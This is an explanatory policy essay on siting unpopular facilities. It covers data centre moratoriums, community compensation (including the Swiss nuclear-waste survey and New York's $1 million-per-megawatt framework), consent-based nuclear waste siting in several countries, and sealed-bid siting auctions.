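Critics often argue that moratoriums just move data centres elsewhere. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* predicts that Hochul's order will drive business to more welcoming states. That is plausible, because developers often seek permits at several sites at once. Their ability to leave would also weaken any town or state that tried to bargain alone.

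There is little evidence that developers move projects between states. A report quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) found many developers expanding in their existing hubs, such as Virginia and Pennsylvania, despite congested grids. The grid operator for much of the Great Plains was offering faster connections, but the report found very little activity in several of the states it serves. These findings date from February, before any state had imposed a moratorium. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), from the same month, reports that the research firm Sightline's database listed only nine cancelled projects and that most affected projects faced delays.

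Cancellations have continued since then. Quality Technology Services abandoned a 2,100-acre project near a Virginia battlefield in July after protests and lawsuits, according to S&P Global. Amazon also dropped four planned data centres in Northern Virginia, and the land will go to housing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. After a cancellation, the developer may build the same capacity elsewhere, expand a site it already has, or build less, so a cancelled project is not necessarily displaced. To show displacement, a researcher would need to find that after some places imposed a pause, applications rose faster in neighbouring places without one than in similar places further away.

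There is better evidence that pauses affect where in a small area a developer builds, when it applies and how it gets power. Aurora, Colorado, is an example of the first two effects. On 23 November its council halted new applications across much of the city until September 2027 at the latest, but left undeveloped land to the east open to data centres. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) reports that Microsoft applied to build a data centre hours before the halt took effect. On the same evening the mayor announced that another developer, Vantage, had abandoned a 500 MW project for which the city had offered up to $39 million in tax rebates. The moratorium was not yet in force, so it can't be credited with Vantage's withdrawal.

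The energy-data company Enverus expected the Texas grid audit to lead more developers to generate their own power. Abbott's September order made that harder while it was in force. Developers are now hurrying to get Texas permits before Hinojosa takes office.

### Arguments for and against a pause

A pause gives officials time to write rules before they face a developer's application, and it helps them bargain. A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq describes moratoriums as leverage that lets governments set standards and a baseline for local negotiations before a project has a right to go ahead. It adds that the rules written during a pause may matter more to developers than the pause itself.

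A pause can be followed by weak rules. In New Mexico, Democrats proposed a statewide moratorium in July, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". Governor-elect Deb Haaland now promises to order a pause on her first day, and legislators are discussing an 18-month pause. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) quotes Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, who fears that politicians who helped bring a huge data centre campus to the state are adopting the idea to weaken the rules that follow. Her co-sponsor Angelica Rubio shares the worry but hopes they are sincere.

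Lost investment is hard to measure. Evans cites an estimate by the research organisation Data Center Watch that opposition blocked or delayed $152 billion of projects in 2025, but this total includes delayed projects that may still be built. Utility Dive reports a BloombergNEF estimate that data centres in Texas could lose up to $8 billion in revenue by early 2027. This figure is revenue rather than profit, and the companies bear the loss first. The host mainly loses tax revenue and construction work, some of which it will get later if the project is eventually built.

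Local pauses can also be legally weak. Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, and a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The commissioners withdrew the moratorium after two weeks and replaced it with a checklist for developers, who can build if they meet the ordinary rules. The developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

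Two other lawsuits challenge county moratoriums on different grounds. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the land could be used for a data centre. It claims vested rights, meaning that a later moratorium cannot take away permission it has already relied on. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that an emergency moratorium requires an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition isn't one. These cases concern pauses that counties adopted quickly or after a developer had begun to spend money, so they give less reason to doubt the legality of a pause that a state legislature passes before developers apply.

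Changing the rules midway gives developers reason to distrust a state's promises, even where the change is lawful. In August Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania removed all data centres from the state's fast-track permit programme, including projects it had already admitted. McGuireWoods now advises developers not to rely on earlier assurances. A developer that takes this advice will offer less in return for a promise of quick approval, so a state that wants to bargain with such promises may first have to limit its own power to impose another pause.

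## Paying a community to accept a facility

People who live near a proposed facility can often stop it even when it would do more good than harm overall. Economists' standard remedy is for those who gain from the facility to pay those who live beside it. Massachusetts based a 1980 hazardous waste siting law on such payments, but no facility was built under it, and in a Swiss survey, offering money halved support for a nuclear waste site. New York State now recommends payments of at least $1 million per megawatt for data centres.

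### The argument for compensation

The theory goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if two parties have clear legal rights and can bargain at no cost, they will reach the outcome with the greatest total value, whichever of them the law initially favours. The law only determines who pays. A developer has to buy the consent of a town that has the right to refuse a waste plant, but if the developer has the right to build, the town could in principle pay it to go elsewhere.

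Neighbours of a new facility often suffer losses that the law does not cover, such as lower property values. In *Not On My Block You Don't* (1977), Michael O'Hare argued that unless someone compensates these neighbours, opponents will block or stall a worthwhile project at each possible site in turn until it fails.

Suppose a waste plant is worth $50 to each of 2 million people in a region, or $100 million in all, and costs each of the 1,000 nearest households $20,000, or $20 million in all. Those households have good reason to attend public hearings and oppose the plant, while hardly any of the 2 million would spend an evening supporting it. Moving the plant would give another 1,000 households the same reason to oppose it. But paying each nearby household between $20,000 and $100,000 would leave both sides better off. O'Hare thought getting this payment right was more important than accurately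 estimating a project's uncompensated social costs, and he suggested using auctions among communities to find the right amount.

Such a bargain is possible only if the facility's total benefits exceed the harm it does locally. The people who gain must also be able to pay, which is easy for one large company and hard for millions of electricity customers who each gain a little. The people who lose must be willing to accept money for the loss. Even then, the two sides may not reach a deal, because bargaining takes time and money and a town's residents have different interests. For example, a council could accept $20 million for a plant that bothers one street and spend it on a library at the other end of town.

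O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983), in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, turned the idea into a siting process in which developers negotiate compensation with neighbours. They gave little attention to the environmental rules that protect people further away, because they did not think defects in those rules were central to the siting problem. This approach makes sense if residents already believe the facility is safe enough and object mainly to having it next door.

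### The Massachusetts siting law

Hazardous waste seemed a good candidate for compensation. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country might soon need as many as 125 new sites. Resources' *Protest Property Rights and Hazardous Waste* reports that companies failed to site a single major facility over the next six years, even though officials and developers assured residents that the risks were negligible.

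Massachusetts drew closely on the work of O'Hare and his colleagues. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act* is still on the books, apart from one section that legislators repealed in 1996. The main steps are:

1. The developer files a notice of intent to build.
2. Within 30 days, the town's chief executive starts to set up a local committee to assess the proposal. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Local assessment committee*, the chief executive chairs it and the head of the local board of health, or a stand-in, has a seat.
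3. The town receives briefings and a preliminary report on the project's impact. Grants for technical assistance help it judge the proposal.
4. The committee negotiates a siting agreement with the developer, covering both mitigation and compensation. Neighbouring towns can petition for compensation of their own.
5. If a majority of the committee votes for the agreement, the chief executive signs it.
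6. If the talks reach an impasse, arbitrators settle the terms. As Justia's *Siting Agreements; Negotiations* (2021) shows, arbitration can establish an agreement in place of the town's signature.

Developers made several proposals in the 1980s, but none led to a facility. One likely reason is that residents cared most about the risk, which a payment does not reduce. People who expected a chemical plant to poison their water did not want to discuss a price.

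The arbitration step probably made matters worse. The law limited a town's grounds for keeping a facility out, so arbitration might still impose an agreement on a committee that refused to sign. That gave opponents a reason to fight the process itself, since taking part could look like accepting the plant.

An earlier 1975 Massachusetts law had more success with ordinary rubbish. It promised a royalty of $1 per ton to any community that agreed to host a regional plant for recovering materials and energy from waste. Haverhill agreed, but its council withdrew because of opposition. North Andover got the plant in 1977, after a nearly unanimous vote at a town meeting. Its residents had less to fear than the neighbours of a hazardous waste plant, and the town could also have refused the plant. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered more.

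Landfill developers in Wisconsin have also negotiated compensation with host communities, and *Compensation for Risks*, by Himmelberger, Ratick and colleagues, studied these agreements for 24 landfills. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours market solutions, cites a 1990 survey in which 86% of New York residents thought benefit packages for host communities were useful in siting. This suggests that most residents did not find the idea of payment offensive, though calling such packages useful in general is easier than accepting a landfill.

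### The Swiss survey

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested whether people would accept money to host a facility that might really have been built near them. In 1993 Switzerland was considering Wolfenschiessen, a small Alpine community, as a site for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste. Interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8% said yes.

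The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum. Some heard an offer of $2,175 per person, others $4,350 or $6,525. Support fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no clear difference. The interviewers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, but only one person changed their mind.

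Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, also gives results for a second group of 206 residents.

| Residents surveyed | Would accept without payment | Would accept with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 | 41.0% | 27.4% |

Support fell about half as much in the second group, by 13.6 points compared with 26.2. But with money on offer, support was almost the same in the two groups, and the remaining difference is well within sampling error. Perhaps about a quarter of people in both places would accept a repository whether or not they were offered money, and the offer put off the other initial supporters.

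### Why support fell

The acceptance condition for a jurisdiction, B + T ≥ C + p × D, can be adapted to a single resident by adding a term M, the value the resident places on doing a civic duty:

B + T + M ≥ C + p × D

Support fell when a payment was offered, so for many residents the offer must have changed something besides T. T is zero without a payment, and the standard view assumes that an offer raises T and changes nothing else, in which case support could only go up.

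Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money crowds out civic duty, so M falls when T rises. The idea comes from Richard Titmuss, who claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors makes people less willing to give. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that the effect of payment would add to the effect of altruism. In Wolfenschiessen, a resident might have agreed to the repository because the country's waste had to go somewhere. Once parliament offered to pay, hosting it became a kind of job that many people did not want.

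Alternatively, residents may have taken the money as a sign of danger, which would raise p or D. They might suspect that a government offering thousands of dollars a year knows about risks it hasn't disclosed. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and only about 6% did. This counts against the explanation, although people don't always know why an offer makes them uneasy.

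Residents may also have refused because they saw the offer as a bribe. In that case T does not count in favour of the site at all, and taking the money may feel like a loss, so a larger offer should not persuade them. Under ordinary crowding out, a large enough offer should still work. Suppose a resident puts the yearly cost and risk of the repository at $6,000 and the value of doing their duty at $7,000, with no other benefit, so they accept without payment. If an offer of $2,175 cuts the value of duty to $2,000, the total benefit is only $4,175 and they refuse. But if the value of duty stays at $2,000, an offer of $6,525 brings the total to $8,525 and they should accept again.

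Only one person in Wolfenschiessen who had refused the first offer accepted a higher one. Either residents' sense of duty kept shrinking as the offers grew, or many would not sell their consent at any price in that range, and the survey doesn't show which. The result does make it less likely that residents were just holding out for more money, since a higher offer should then have won over more of them.

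The survey design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Everyone heard the unpaid question first, so the offer of payment may have made people suspicious of an arrangement they had just accepted for free. A stronger test would ask each person only one version of the question, chosen at random. The offers were also hypothetical, so residents could refuse on principle without giving up any money.

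In a later review, Frey and Jegen found evidence of crowding effects in many countries and many parts of the economy and society. They concluded that these effects can sometimes outweigh the ordinary effect of a price. Frey also worked on the earlier study, so the review is not an independent check. It shows that a payment can backfire, but not how often this happens in siting.

In the University of Virginia's survey on data centres, the median opponent or undecided person said a tax rebate of $10,000 would be enough to change their mind. The survey did not put this question to people who already supported a local data centre, so it could not show whether offering money would reduce their support, as it did in Switzerland.

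### Mitigation, insurance, payment in kind and cash

A developer can spend money on a community in several ways, and they affect different parts of the acceptance condition.

| Form | What it does | Data centre example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Lowers the cost C or the chance of an accident p | Quieter cooling equipment |
| Insurance | Pays for part of the damage D if it happens | A guarantee against falling house prices |
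| Payment in kind | Provides a benefit T as goods or services | A new childcare centre |
| Cash | Provides a benefit T as money | A yearly payment to each household |

Mitigation should usually come first, because a developer that can make a fan quieter for $1 million has no good reason to pay residents $2 million to put up with the noise. It is also the option hardest to mistake for a bribe. Insurance, unlike a cash payment, protects residents if house prices fall. This is useful when a developer and a town disagree about that risk, because a developer that thinks prices won't fall will expect a guarantee to cost it little, while a worried resident may value it highly.

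Comments on New York's plans show that the form of payment can matter. Reinvent Albany's *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) calls for spending on measures that reduce the harm to a place or a whole community, and opposes "goodies" meant to buy off individual residents. In *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), the Building Decarbonization Coalition and 46 other organisations ask for money to be spent on home energy upgrades, including heat pumps, batteries and rooftop solar panels. These upgrades would benefit individual households, but they would also offset higher electricity bills, one of the main complaints about data centres.

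### New York's benchmark

New York published its Community Investment Framework on 15 September 2026, two months after Governor Hochul's order paused permits for large data centres. In the framework's main recommendation, the state's economic development agency, Empire State Development, advises towns to seek at least $1 million for every megawatt that a data centre will draw from the utility. Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026) gives the state's example of $50 million for a 50 MW site.

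Much of the money would go into a fund that local officials manage and could spend on roads, water systems, housing, schools or childcare, among other things. Developers would also make "good neighbour" commitments on noise, lighting, water use and landscaping, and report each year on jobs, water, energy and payments to the fund. The framework recommends limiting non-disclosure agreements to trade secrets and commercially sensitive information, which addresses the common complaint that officials negotiate in secret. Tom's Hardware's *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* adds that towns should plan for the upkeep of anything built with the money and for the data centre's closure.

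In a statement quoted in CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*, the agency's president, Hope Knight, justified the payments by saying that data centres, unlike traditional manufacturing, are "not major local job generators". This matches the evidence on jobs. A data centre therefore has to compensate its town through taxes or a direct payment, rather than partly through wages as a car plant does.

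A payment of $1 million per megawatt is significantly higher than host communities typically get, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises clients on the framework. But the Carnegie model puts the cost of delay to a developer at about $15,000 per megawatt per day, so the payment equals the cost of about 67 days of delay. It is also about 1% of the value the same model puts on a US data centre. The developer can therefore probably afford to pay, provided the payment buys it a faster and more secure approval.

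The headline figure may overstate what towns receive. Towns and developers negotiate the timing of payments, and $50 million paid in equal instalments over 20 years is worth about $29 million today at a 6% discount rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that the framework could bring in $9 billion, based on requests for 9,000 MW from the state's grid, but developers may never build many of those projects. Because the benchmark counts only power from the utility, a developer that runs its own gas turbines could argue that it owes little, even though its neighbours get more noise and exhaust.

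The framework does not require developers to pay, so a town's bargaining power still depends on its control of zoning and local permits. A long list of demands can also lead a developer to withdraw. Tom's Hardware reports that Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania, made 43 demands over a proposed data centre. The developer cancelled its application and filed a new one, and the town accused it of seeking approval "by tantrum".

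New York's sales tax exemption for large data centres works against these payments. A state that grants such an exemption may give the developer more than the developer gives the town, since typical state incentives are $3.4 million per megawatt in the Carnegie model. Brown reports in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* that Hochul has asked legislators to repeal the exemption.

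### Noise and bills instead of radiation

Payment is more likely to win support for a data centre than for a nuclear waste site. In Wolfenschiessen, half the residents were willing to host a waste site without payment, apparently in part from a sense of duty, so an offer of money could greatly reduce support. Only 27% of US adults favour a local AI data centre, and more than half of the supporters in Gallup's survey mentioned jobs. People who support a data centre because it will benefit their town have little reason to change their minds when payment adds to those benefits.

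Residents are also less likely to see payment as a sign of hidden danger when it is for a data centre than when it is for a nuclear waste repository. They can visit an existing data centre, listen to it at night and ask the neighbours about their water pressure. A town can write a noise limit into the agreement and measure whether the operator keeps to it. Nobody can check whether a repository will leak in a thousand years. Secrecy would weaken this advantage, because residents who don't know who will use the building or how much water it needs have more reason to wonder what the payment is for.

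Residents may still see payments as bribes. Reinvent Albany worries about buying off residents, and a similar concern may have put people off in Switzerland. People who think AI itself is harmful may react similarly to an offer from an AI company. New York's framework may cause less offence because it relies mainly on a public fund, while the Swiss offer was a personal payment. No one has yet tested this by offering otherwise identical data centres to randomly chosen groups of residents, some with a payment and some without. The experiment would cost the state little compared with the billions of dollars its towns may soon ask developers for.

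Higher electricity bills are harder to address through a host agreement, because paying one town doesn't help households elsewhere whose rates go up. Hochul's order asks regulators to consider a separate New York Grid Acceleration Fund for this. According to Reason, which calls it a slush fund, developers would have to pay upfront for grid improvements, support new clean energy and contribute to an insurance pool. If the fund works, the host town would only have to negotiate over burdens on its own residents.

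## Consent, vetoes and volunteer sites

Under the Massachusetts waste law, arbitrators could settle terms for a town that refused to sign. Consent-based siting rules this out, because a developer builds only where the host has agreed and could have refused. Governments have tried it mainly for nuclear waste, often after failing to impose a site. Finland, Sweden and Canada have each chosen a permanent repository site with a local community's agreement. The United States began looking in the early 1980s and still has no working site, partly because towns and states have disagreed about the same land.

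### The terms of consent

A consent rule has to specify who gives consent, what they must know when they give it, how long they have to change their minds, and whether a higher level of government can override a refusal.

A council can give consent quickly, but voters may replace it at the next election, and the people nearest the site may live outside the town's boundary. A council that doesn't know a data centre's peak water demand can't judge what it is approving. The right to withdraw is most useful to a host once it has seen how the project is turning out, which is also when withdrawal costs the developer most. If a legislature can reverse the host's refusal by majority vote, the host has little more than a right to object.

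### Yucca Mountain

In December 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to stop comparing sites for a nuclear waste repository and study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada objected and had a formal right to disapprove of the site, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override it. Governor Kenny Guinn used this right in April 2002, and by July Congress had overruled him.

Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and in Washington. The Obama administration halted work and set up a Blue Ribbon Commission, which recommended a consent-based approach, according to Oyez's background to a later court case. Yucca Mountain is still the country's only designated site and holds no waste, according to StateImpact Oklahoma's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). Nevada's political opposition has helped keep the site empty for decades, although its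 legal veto lasted about three months.

### Finland, Sweden and Canada

Finland gives a municipality an absolute veto over a major nuclear facility, but only before the government issues a "decision in principle" that the project is good for society. A company needs this decision before it can build, and the government can't issue it if the local council objects. Posiva, the nuclear utilities' waste company, studied four places in detail for a waste repository and in 1999 proposed Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The council agreed by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and parliament ratified the decision in May 2001. After that, Eurajoki could no longer stop the repository, although regulators could.

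In 1992 the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, invited municipalities to volunteer to be studied as possible waste sites. Storuman and Malå, in the north, allowed preliminary work but rejected further work in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. It later concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, beside a nuclear plant in the municipality of Östhammar. Östhammar's council approved the site in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022. Swedish law allows the government to override a municipality's refusal if a waste site is of the utmost national importance and no better one is available, but it didn't need to use that power for Forsmark.

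Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear power companies fund, began looking for a waste site in 2010, and 22 communities came forward. They could drop out at any time before a final agreement, though this veto rested on the organisation's promise rather than on a statute. By 2024 two areas remained, both in Ontario. Ignace, a small town in the north-west, voted in July to accept the site, and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November to go on to the next stage. The organisation chose their area later that month.

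The Canadian case also shows how hard it is to identify the host. The site is about 40 km from Ignace, outside the town's limits. Wabigoon Lake described its vote as agreement to further assessment rather than approval of the repository. Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because the organisation had not recognised it as a host.

| Host | Payments | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | $10 million a year, then $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object; it never accepted | No waste; work halted |
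| Eurajoki, Finland | Property tax, and help from Posiva with a new home for the elderly | Repository built; Posiva applied for an operating licence in 2021 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | A quarter of a local development package worth 1.5–2 billion kronor | Construction began in January 2025 |
| Ignace, Canada | C$170 million over about 80 years | Under regulatory review; opening planned for the early 2040s |

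The three countries that let a community refuse have a site, and the country that overrode its host's objections does not. Four cases can't prove that the veto made the difference. Other conditions may also have helped, since Eurajoki and Östhammar already had reactors, and neither Finland nor Sweden has states that could block a willing municipality.

### A willing town in an unwilling state

When Congress singled out Nevada in 1987, it also created the office of Nuclear Waste Negotiator to find a state or tribe that would volunteer to host a repository or a temporary store. The negotiator offered grants of $100,000 for an initial study and more for later stages. Some counties applied, but their states or voters stopped them. Wyoming's governor refused to let Fremont County continue in 1992, and voters in Grant County, North Dakota, removed commissioners who had applied. The office closed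 in 1995 without finding a host.

Private companies then tried to build temporary stores for spent nuclear fuel, and again local and state governments disagreed. In New Mexico, a group of local governments called the Eddy-Lea Energy Alliance had set aside 1,000 acres near Carlsbad and Hobbs. In 2015 it signed a memorandum with the company Holtec for a store of up to 10,000 canisters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency, approved a first phase in 2023. That year New Mexico banned the storage of high-level waste without the state's explicit consent.

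Holtec cancelled the project in October 2025, citing an "untenable path forward" in New Mexico. The American Nuclear Society's *Holtec pulls out of New Mexico SNF interim storage project* (2025) reports that the alliance had considered suing the state and would have let Holtec look for sites elsewhere if the company paid half the legal costs.

Andrews County, Texas, which already had a disposal site for low-level waste, supported a store for spent fuel in 2015, but its commissioners opposed it in July 2021. On 13 September the NRC licensed Interim Storage Partners to build it anyway, four days after Governor Greg Abbott signed a bill to block it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Spent fuel facility receives NRC license*. CBS News reported that the licence covered 5,000 metric tons at first and up to 40,000, for as long as 40 years.

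Texas sued, and on 18 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the state in NRC v. Texas. The court held that only parties to the NRC's licensing proceeding can ask a court to review the commission's decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Texas had sent comments but had not become a party. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that this meant the state where the waste would go "cannot be heard in court", as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Back Temporary Texas Nuclear Waste Storage Site* reports.

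The court did not decide whether a state's consent is necessary or whether the NRC may license private storage away from reactors at all, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025). The ruling made little practical difference. In both states, the company had won the legal argument that mattered most to its licence, but the state still got the outcome it wanted. Interim Storage Partners said it would not go ahead without Texas's consent, and Abbott's office repeated that the site would break state law, according to The Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage* (2025). Holtec expected to get its own licence back after the ruling but gave up four months later.

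Requiring consent at several levels makes a site harder to find, especially if all the candidates are in one state. Suppose every town and every state has an even chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that a given town and its state both agree is then 25%. With ten candidate towns in ten different states, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. With all ten in the same state, it is 50%, because a refusal by the state rules out all of them. It therefore makes sense to ask many states first and then look for towns in the willing ones.

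### The 2026 nuclear campuses

The Department of Energy did roughly this in January 2026, when it invited states to say whether they would host a "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus", which would combine making nuclear fuel, reprocessing used fuel and disposing of waste. *Department of Energy Seeks Hosts for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) describes a voluntary partnership and asks states what incentives and risk-sharing they would want. The department received 28 applications from 26 states. It signed memorandums with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho in July, and with West Virginia in September.

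The first five states' memorandums are non-binding, according to POWER's *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE's Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses*. The Associated Press's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus* (2026) therefore overstates their commitment when it describes them as having agreed to take waste from around the country in exchange for federal help and jobs. On 1 December the Energy Department said it was drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, none of which is final. Idaho's governor's office says it is also still negotiating, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026), although the governor has ruled out burying spent fuel above the state's main aquifer.

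Rorie (2026), in *DOE solicits information from states on nuclear lifecycle hubs*, reports the view of at least one source that states may find it more attractive to host waste along with a nuclear industry than to store waste alone. Utah's history fits that view. For years the state fought a plan by a group of utilities and the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a small tribe, to store spent fuel on the tribe's reservation in Tooele County. Utah now wants a campus with a permanent repository in the same county. The tribe would have collected the rent under the earlier plan, while the state expects the new one to bring it jobs and investment.

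The department lists data centres, along with reactors and factories, as things a state may add to the campus, and Utah's application includes a data centre, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026). A governor may see a data centre as a reason to accept the rest of the campus, but residents may disagree, since Gallup found more opposition to local AI data centres than to local nuclear plants.

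The three states differ in how they treat their own communities. Oklahoma promises that towns, counties and Tribal Nations will compete to host the campus, and that if a community doesn't want it, "that is the end of it for that community". At least four cities, including Alva and Altus, have expressed interest. Tennessee's governor applied before the counties had agreed. The state is studying land in five counties, and commissioners in three of them (Rhea, Clay and Morgan) voted against the campus this autumn, according to WPLN News' *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026). All three were still on the state's list in December.

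Oklahoma's rule is better on paper, but its towns may not know what they are volunteering for. State of Oklahoma's *Questions and answers* says the state did not apply to store the country's used fuel, but further down it says the application proposes sealing used fuel in deep boreholes. The benefits are uncertain as well. The department estimates nearly 25,000 jobs and up to $10 billion in state and local tax revenue, according to StateImpact Oklahoma's *Oklahoma considered for nuclear energy ‘lifecycle innovation campus’* (2026), while State of Oklahoma's *A win for the whole state, not only for energy* gives no job figure and says more studies are needed first. A town should have written answers about both the used fuel and the benefits before it votes.

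Even if a town and its state agree to host a new disposal site, Congress still has to approve it. Adding more candidate sites doesn't help secure that approval, because Congress could block all of them at once.

### Poor and dependent volunteers

One objection to volunteer siting is that the volunteers may have little choice. Most of the governments that took the Nuclear Waste Negotiator's first grants were Native American tribes, many of them poor. A payment is worth more to a community that can't afford to repair its school, so it will accept a burden for a sum that a richer place would refuse. Burdens may therefore collect in the poorest places even if every host volunteers.

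Defenders of volunteer siting reply that forbidding the deal leaves the community just as poor and takes away an option it wanted. Tribal leaders made this argument themselves, and found it patronising when outsiders told them what they could do with their land. This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not excuse a government that neglects a town's school or water supply until the town agrees to take waste.

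A better remedy is to make less of the money depend on a town agreeing to host. Sweden's nuclear industry promised three-quarters of its development package to whichever of the two finalists did not get the repository. Östhammar was chosen, so Oskarshamn gained more from the package. A state could do something similar for data centres by paying for every candidate town's lawyers and engineers, whether or not the town ends up hosting.

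Volunteers may also depend on the industry already. The reactors at Eurajoki and Östhammar supplied jobs and tax revenue long before the councils voted, and a town may hesitate to refuse its largest employer. But residents who have lived beside a nuclear site know more about what it is like than people who haven't. Dependence doesn't guarantee agreement. Andrews County turned against spent fuel despite its existing waste business, and Rhea County's commissioners rejected the Tennessee campus even though the county has the Watts Bar nuclear plant. St. Joseph County, Indiana, refused a new data centre near the huge one it already had.

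### When everyone refuses

If every community can veto a nuclear waste repository, all of them may do so, and the waste will stay where it is. The United States keeps more than 90,000 tons of spent fuel at 80 sites, and a third of the population lives within 50 miles of one. The towns around those reactors agreed, at most, to a power plant, but they have become long-term waste stores because nobody else would take the fuel. A national government could reasonably argue that forcing one community to take the waste is better than leaving it at 80 sites where the residents never agreed to store it.

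Imposing a site has not worked in the United States, so denying communities a veto may lead to another stalled project like the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository. Sweden's limited power to override a local veto looks like a sensible compromise. The government must first look for a willing host, and can use the power only if the need is exceptional and no better site exists. But a council that expects to lose its veto may bargain for money instead of deciding whether it wants the facility.

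A government has less reason to override a town that refuses a data centre than one that refuses a nuclear waste repository. If no town accepts a data centre, the country loses investment and computing capacity, but no dangerous material is left somewhere less safe. Data centres can also be built on many more sites, because they don't need a particular kind of rock.

### Withdrawing consent from a data centre

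SKB chose a repository site 17 years after its first invitation to communities, and Canada chose one after 14. Communities had time to read studies, hold a vote and change their minds before anyone started digging. A company can build a large data centre in under two years, which may be less than one council term. If the $32 billion cost of Stargate Abilene were spread evenly over 20 months, the developer would spend $1.6 billion a month. If the town withdrew halfway through, the developer could move the chips but would lose much of the rest of its investment.

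No developer would accept a town's open-ended right to withdraw on those terms, because the town could use it to demand more money each month. The town also couldn't afford to compensate the developer for closing a finished site, which would be worth about a hundred times the payment that New York recommends.

A town could more easily get a right to withdraw that applies only before construction starts. The developer would publish its plans for power, water, noise and backup generators, and the council would then have, say, six months to withdraw at no cost. A six-month delay would be expensive, but most projects wait longer than that for a grid connection, so the withdrawal period may not add any delay if the two overlap.

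The town could also give its consent in stages. Amazon's campus near New Carlisle is due to nearly double its power capacity by 2028. A county that agreed to the first half of such a campus could measure its noise and water use for a year, then vote on the second half. The developer would keep what it had built and would have a strong reason to run it quietly. But it would have to either build a small substation and enlarge it later, or risk paying for a larger one than it turned out to need.

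Once the site is running, the town's best protection is probably a power to limit operations when the operator breaks a specific promise. For example, if the site exceeds its noise limit, the town could make the operator switch off some servers until it complies. The town couldn't use this power just because it regretted the deal, as it could with a right to withdraw.

If the agreement sets no deadline for a host to withdraw its consent, American courts may set one through the doctrine of vested rights, which the developer in Chatham County, North Carolina, is now invoking. States differ on how much a developer must spend in reliance on a permit before its rights vest, so neither side can be sure when the host's consent became final.

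## Choosing a host by bidding

When several communities could host a facility, the one that minds it least should usually have it. But only the communities know how much they mind, and the prospect of compensation gives them a reason to exaggerate. *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick, 1985) gives the example of a community that would accept a facility for $50,000. If it knows all the others will ask for at least $100,000, it can ask for $99,999 and still make the lowest bid. Economists have designed bidding rules to limit this exaggeration, but governments have seldom used them.

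### The sealed-bid rule

In *A sealed-bid auction mechanism for siting noxious facilities*, Kunreuther and Kleindorfer (1986) proposed an auction in which each of N communities secretly names the payment it would need to host the facility. The lowest bidder hosts it and receives the amount it bid, and every other community pays its own bid divided by N − 1. This discourages exaggeration, because a community that asks for too much will pay more if the facility goes elsewhere.

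Let c be a community's cost of hosting, meaning how much worse off it would be with the facility on its own land than in another community, before any payments. If it bids b and hosts, it loses c − b. If another community hosts, it loses b/(N − 1). Raising the bid reduces the first loss but increases the second. A cautious community that knows nothing about the other bids will try to limit its worst possible loss, which is smallest when the two are equal:

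c − b = b/(N − 1)

b = c × (N − 1)/N

The cautious bid is therefore below the true cost, and a community that makes it loses c/N whoever hosts. If everyone bids this way, each bid is the same fraction of the bidder's true cost, so the community with the lowest cost makes the lowest bid. Here is an example with three communities.

| Community | Cost of hosting | Bid | Payment | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
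| A | 90 | 60 | Pays 30 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 40 | Pays 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 20 | Receives 20 | 10 |

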